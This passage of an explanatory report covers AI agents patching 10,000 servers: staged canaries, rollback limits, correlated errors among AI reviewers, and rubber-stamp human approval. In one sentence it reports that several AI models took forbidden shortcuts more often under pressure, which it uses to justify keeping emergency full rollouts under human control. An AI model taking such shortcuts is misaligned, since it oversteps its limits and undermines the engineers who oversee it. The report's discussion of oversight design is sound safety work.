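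| 7–10.5 | It patches the rest, 500 at a time | 10,000 | J |
| 10.5–72 | It runs the load tests and month-end jobs, checks every server again and removes the filter | 10,000 | J |

If CISA's rules require a forensic check, the agent must also save each server's memory before patching it. The schedule leaves some room for this within the recommended 24 hours. Inside Privacy reports that CISA's guidance recommends starting to contain affected systems between 6 and 24 hours after the flaw enters the KEV catalogue. If staff find signs of a break-in, they should isolate those servers first, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder.

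The staged rollout helps most with common faults. If the patch breaks 3% of servers, installing it on all 10,000 at once would break about 300, but the first 100 canaries would very probably reveal the fault after about three had broken. If the patch breaks only 0.1%, the agent would probably need all 3,000 servers in the next step to notice, and by then about three would have broken instead of ten. Saving seven servers doesn't justify leaving 7,000 unpatched for two more hours. The 3,000-server step is worthwhile mainly for faults that corrupt shared data or appear under heavy load, where one failure can spread.

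### If attackers strike during the rollout

On this schedule, the average server waits about seven and a half hours for the patch. If the filter blocks nine out of ten attacks from the end of the first hour, that wait is equivalent to about 1.6 hours without the filter. But if an attacker needs only one server to reach the whole network, the company is exposed until the agent patches the last server, after ten and a half hours, which is equivalent to about two hours without the filter.

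If attackers get past the filter in the fifth hour, the agent should disconnect any unpatched servers that the company can spare and ask the engineer whether to skip the remaining waits. By then, 1,000 patched servers will have been running for a while, so the case for speed under the cost model is much stronger than it was at the start. Microsoft can install a change across all of Azure at once if a vulnerability is extremely critical, though it says such exceptions are very rare. A person should control that option, because several AI models used forbidden shortcuts more often under pressure.

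### If a rollback brings the flaw back

Rolling back the first 100 servers adds little risk because the other 9,900 are still unpatched, but rolling back 8,000 would make most of the company vulnerable again. Automatic rollback in the urgent column therefore ends at 3,000 servers. After that, the agent should pause the rollout and let a person compare the damage from the patch with the risk of an attack. The filter has to be working before any rollback begins.

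The agent may not need to roll back everything. If the only canaries that crash have an old storage driver, the agent can keep servers with that driver behind the filter and patch the others. Azure's automated monitoring likewise bases rollout and rollback decisions on the scope and severity of a problem, according to Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment with AIOps*.

Microsoft also has a tool called Known Issue Rollback, which can remotely switch off a single faulty change in a Windows update and leave the rest in place. It covers only non-security changes. It keeps the old code on the machine, which would be unsafe if that code contained the vulnerability.

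### If every agent makes the same mistake

Suppose three AI reviewers each miss one faulty patch in ten. If their mistakes were independent, only one faulty patch in 1,000 would get past all three. If they all missed the same patches, one in ten would still get through, and the extra reviewers would add nothing.

Different AI models tend to make the same mistakes when they write code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed.

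The overlap can be larger between copies of one model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The effective number of forecasters is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, here about 0.68. At that correlation, 100 agents would be equivalent to only about 1.5. The correlation may be different for patch reviews, but adding copies of one reviewer is unlikely to help much.

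Buying a model from another company may not help much either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These figures probably overstate the models' shared blind spots, since an unforeseeable event makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, and found that errors became more similar as models improved. An operator should therefore test whether two models miss the same faulty patches. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) supports this approach over assuming that models from different companies fail differently.

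Crash counts, saved files and fixed rollout limits are better safeguards because they don't depend on a model's judgment. Staggering installs also helps, because if agents at 1,000 hospitals install a patch in the same minute, none of them can learn from another's failure. For routine patches, each agent could start after a random delay of a few days. Within one company, an agent should never patch a system and its backup in the same step. Azure similarly updates paired regions one at a time.

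### If an old system has no tests

The hospital may have only one laboratory system, with no automated tests and no second machine to use as a canary. An agent can still compare the old and new versions, as DeepDiff does. It can record a week of real inputs and outputs, then run the same inputs through a patched copy. This won't catch problems with files that didn't arrive that week, and someone who knows the system has to judge any differences. The hospital has to start recording before an emergency, because a week of recording won't fit within a three-day deadline.

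If the hospital can't make a copy, Souppaya and Scarfone's plan for machines that staff can't patch is a better fit. The hospital would isolate the system, add other protections, and regularly review whether those protections still work and whether the system is worth keeping. The NCSC warned in 2026 that some old technology may no longer be viable if nobody can secure it.

### If human approval becomes a formality

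An engineer who approves 50 patches a week and never finds a problem will probably stop looking for one. *From Assistance to Agency* warns that reviewers may trust an agent's work too readily, and the approval boards in the FCA's study rarely rejected a major change. *Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era* (2025) argues that accountability can't pass to an agent, so people must remain responsible for installing patches. That is a good reason to keep someone in charge, but that person won't catch faults by only signing off on patches.

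The proposed cadence requires fewer approvals and places most of them after the first canaries, when the engineer has results to examine. Each approval request should list the systems that depend on the software, any unfinished checks and the consequences of a failed rollback. The engineer should briefly record the reason for the decision.

A company can also measure whether engineers catch faulty patches when they review them. It could occasionally submit a patch with a known fault, block it from reaching real servers, and see whether the engineer rejects it. If engineers approve nearly all of these patches, the company should redesign the review or spend the engineers' time on more tests.
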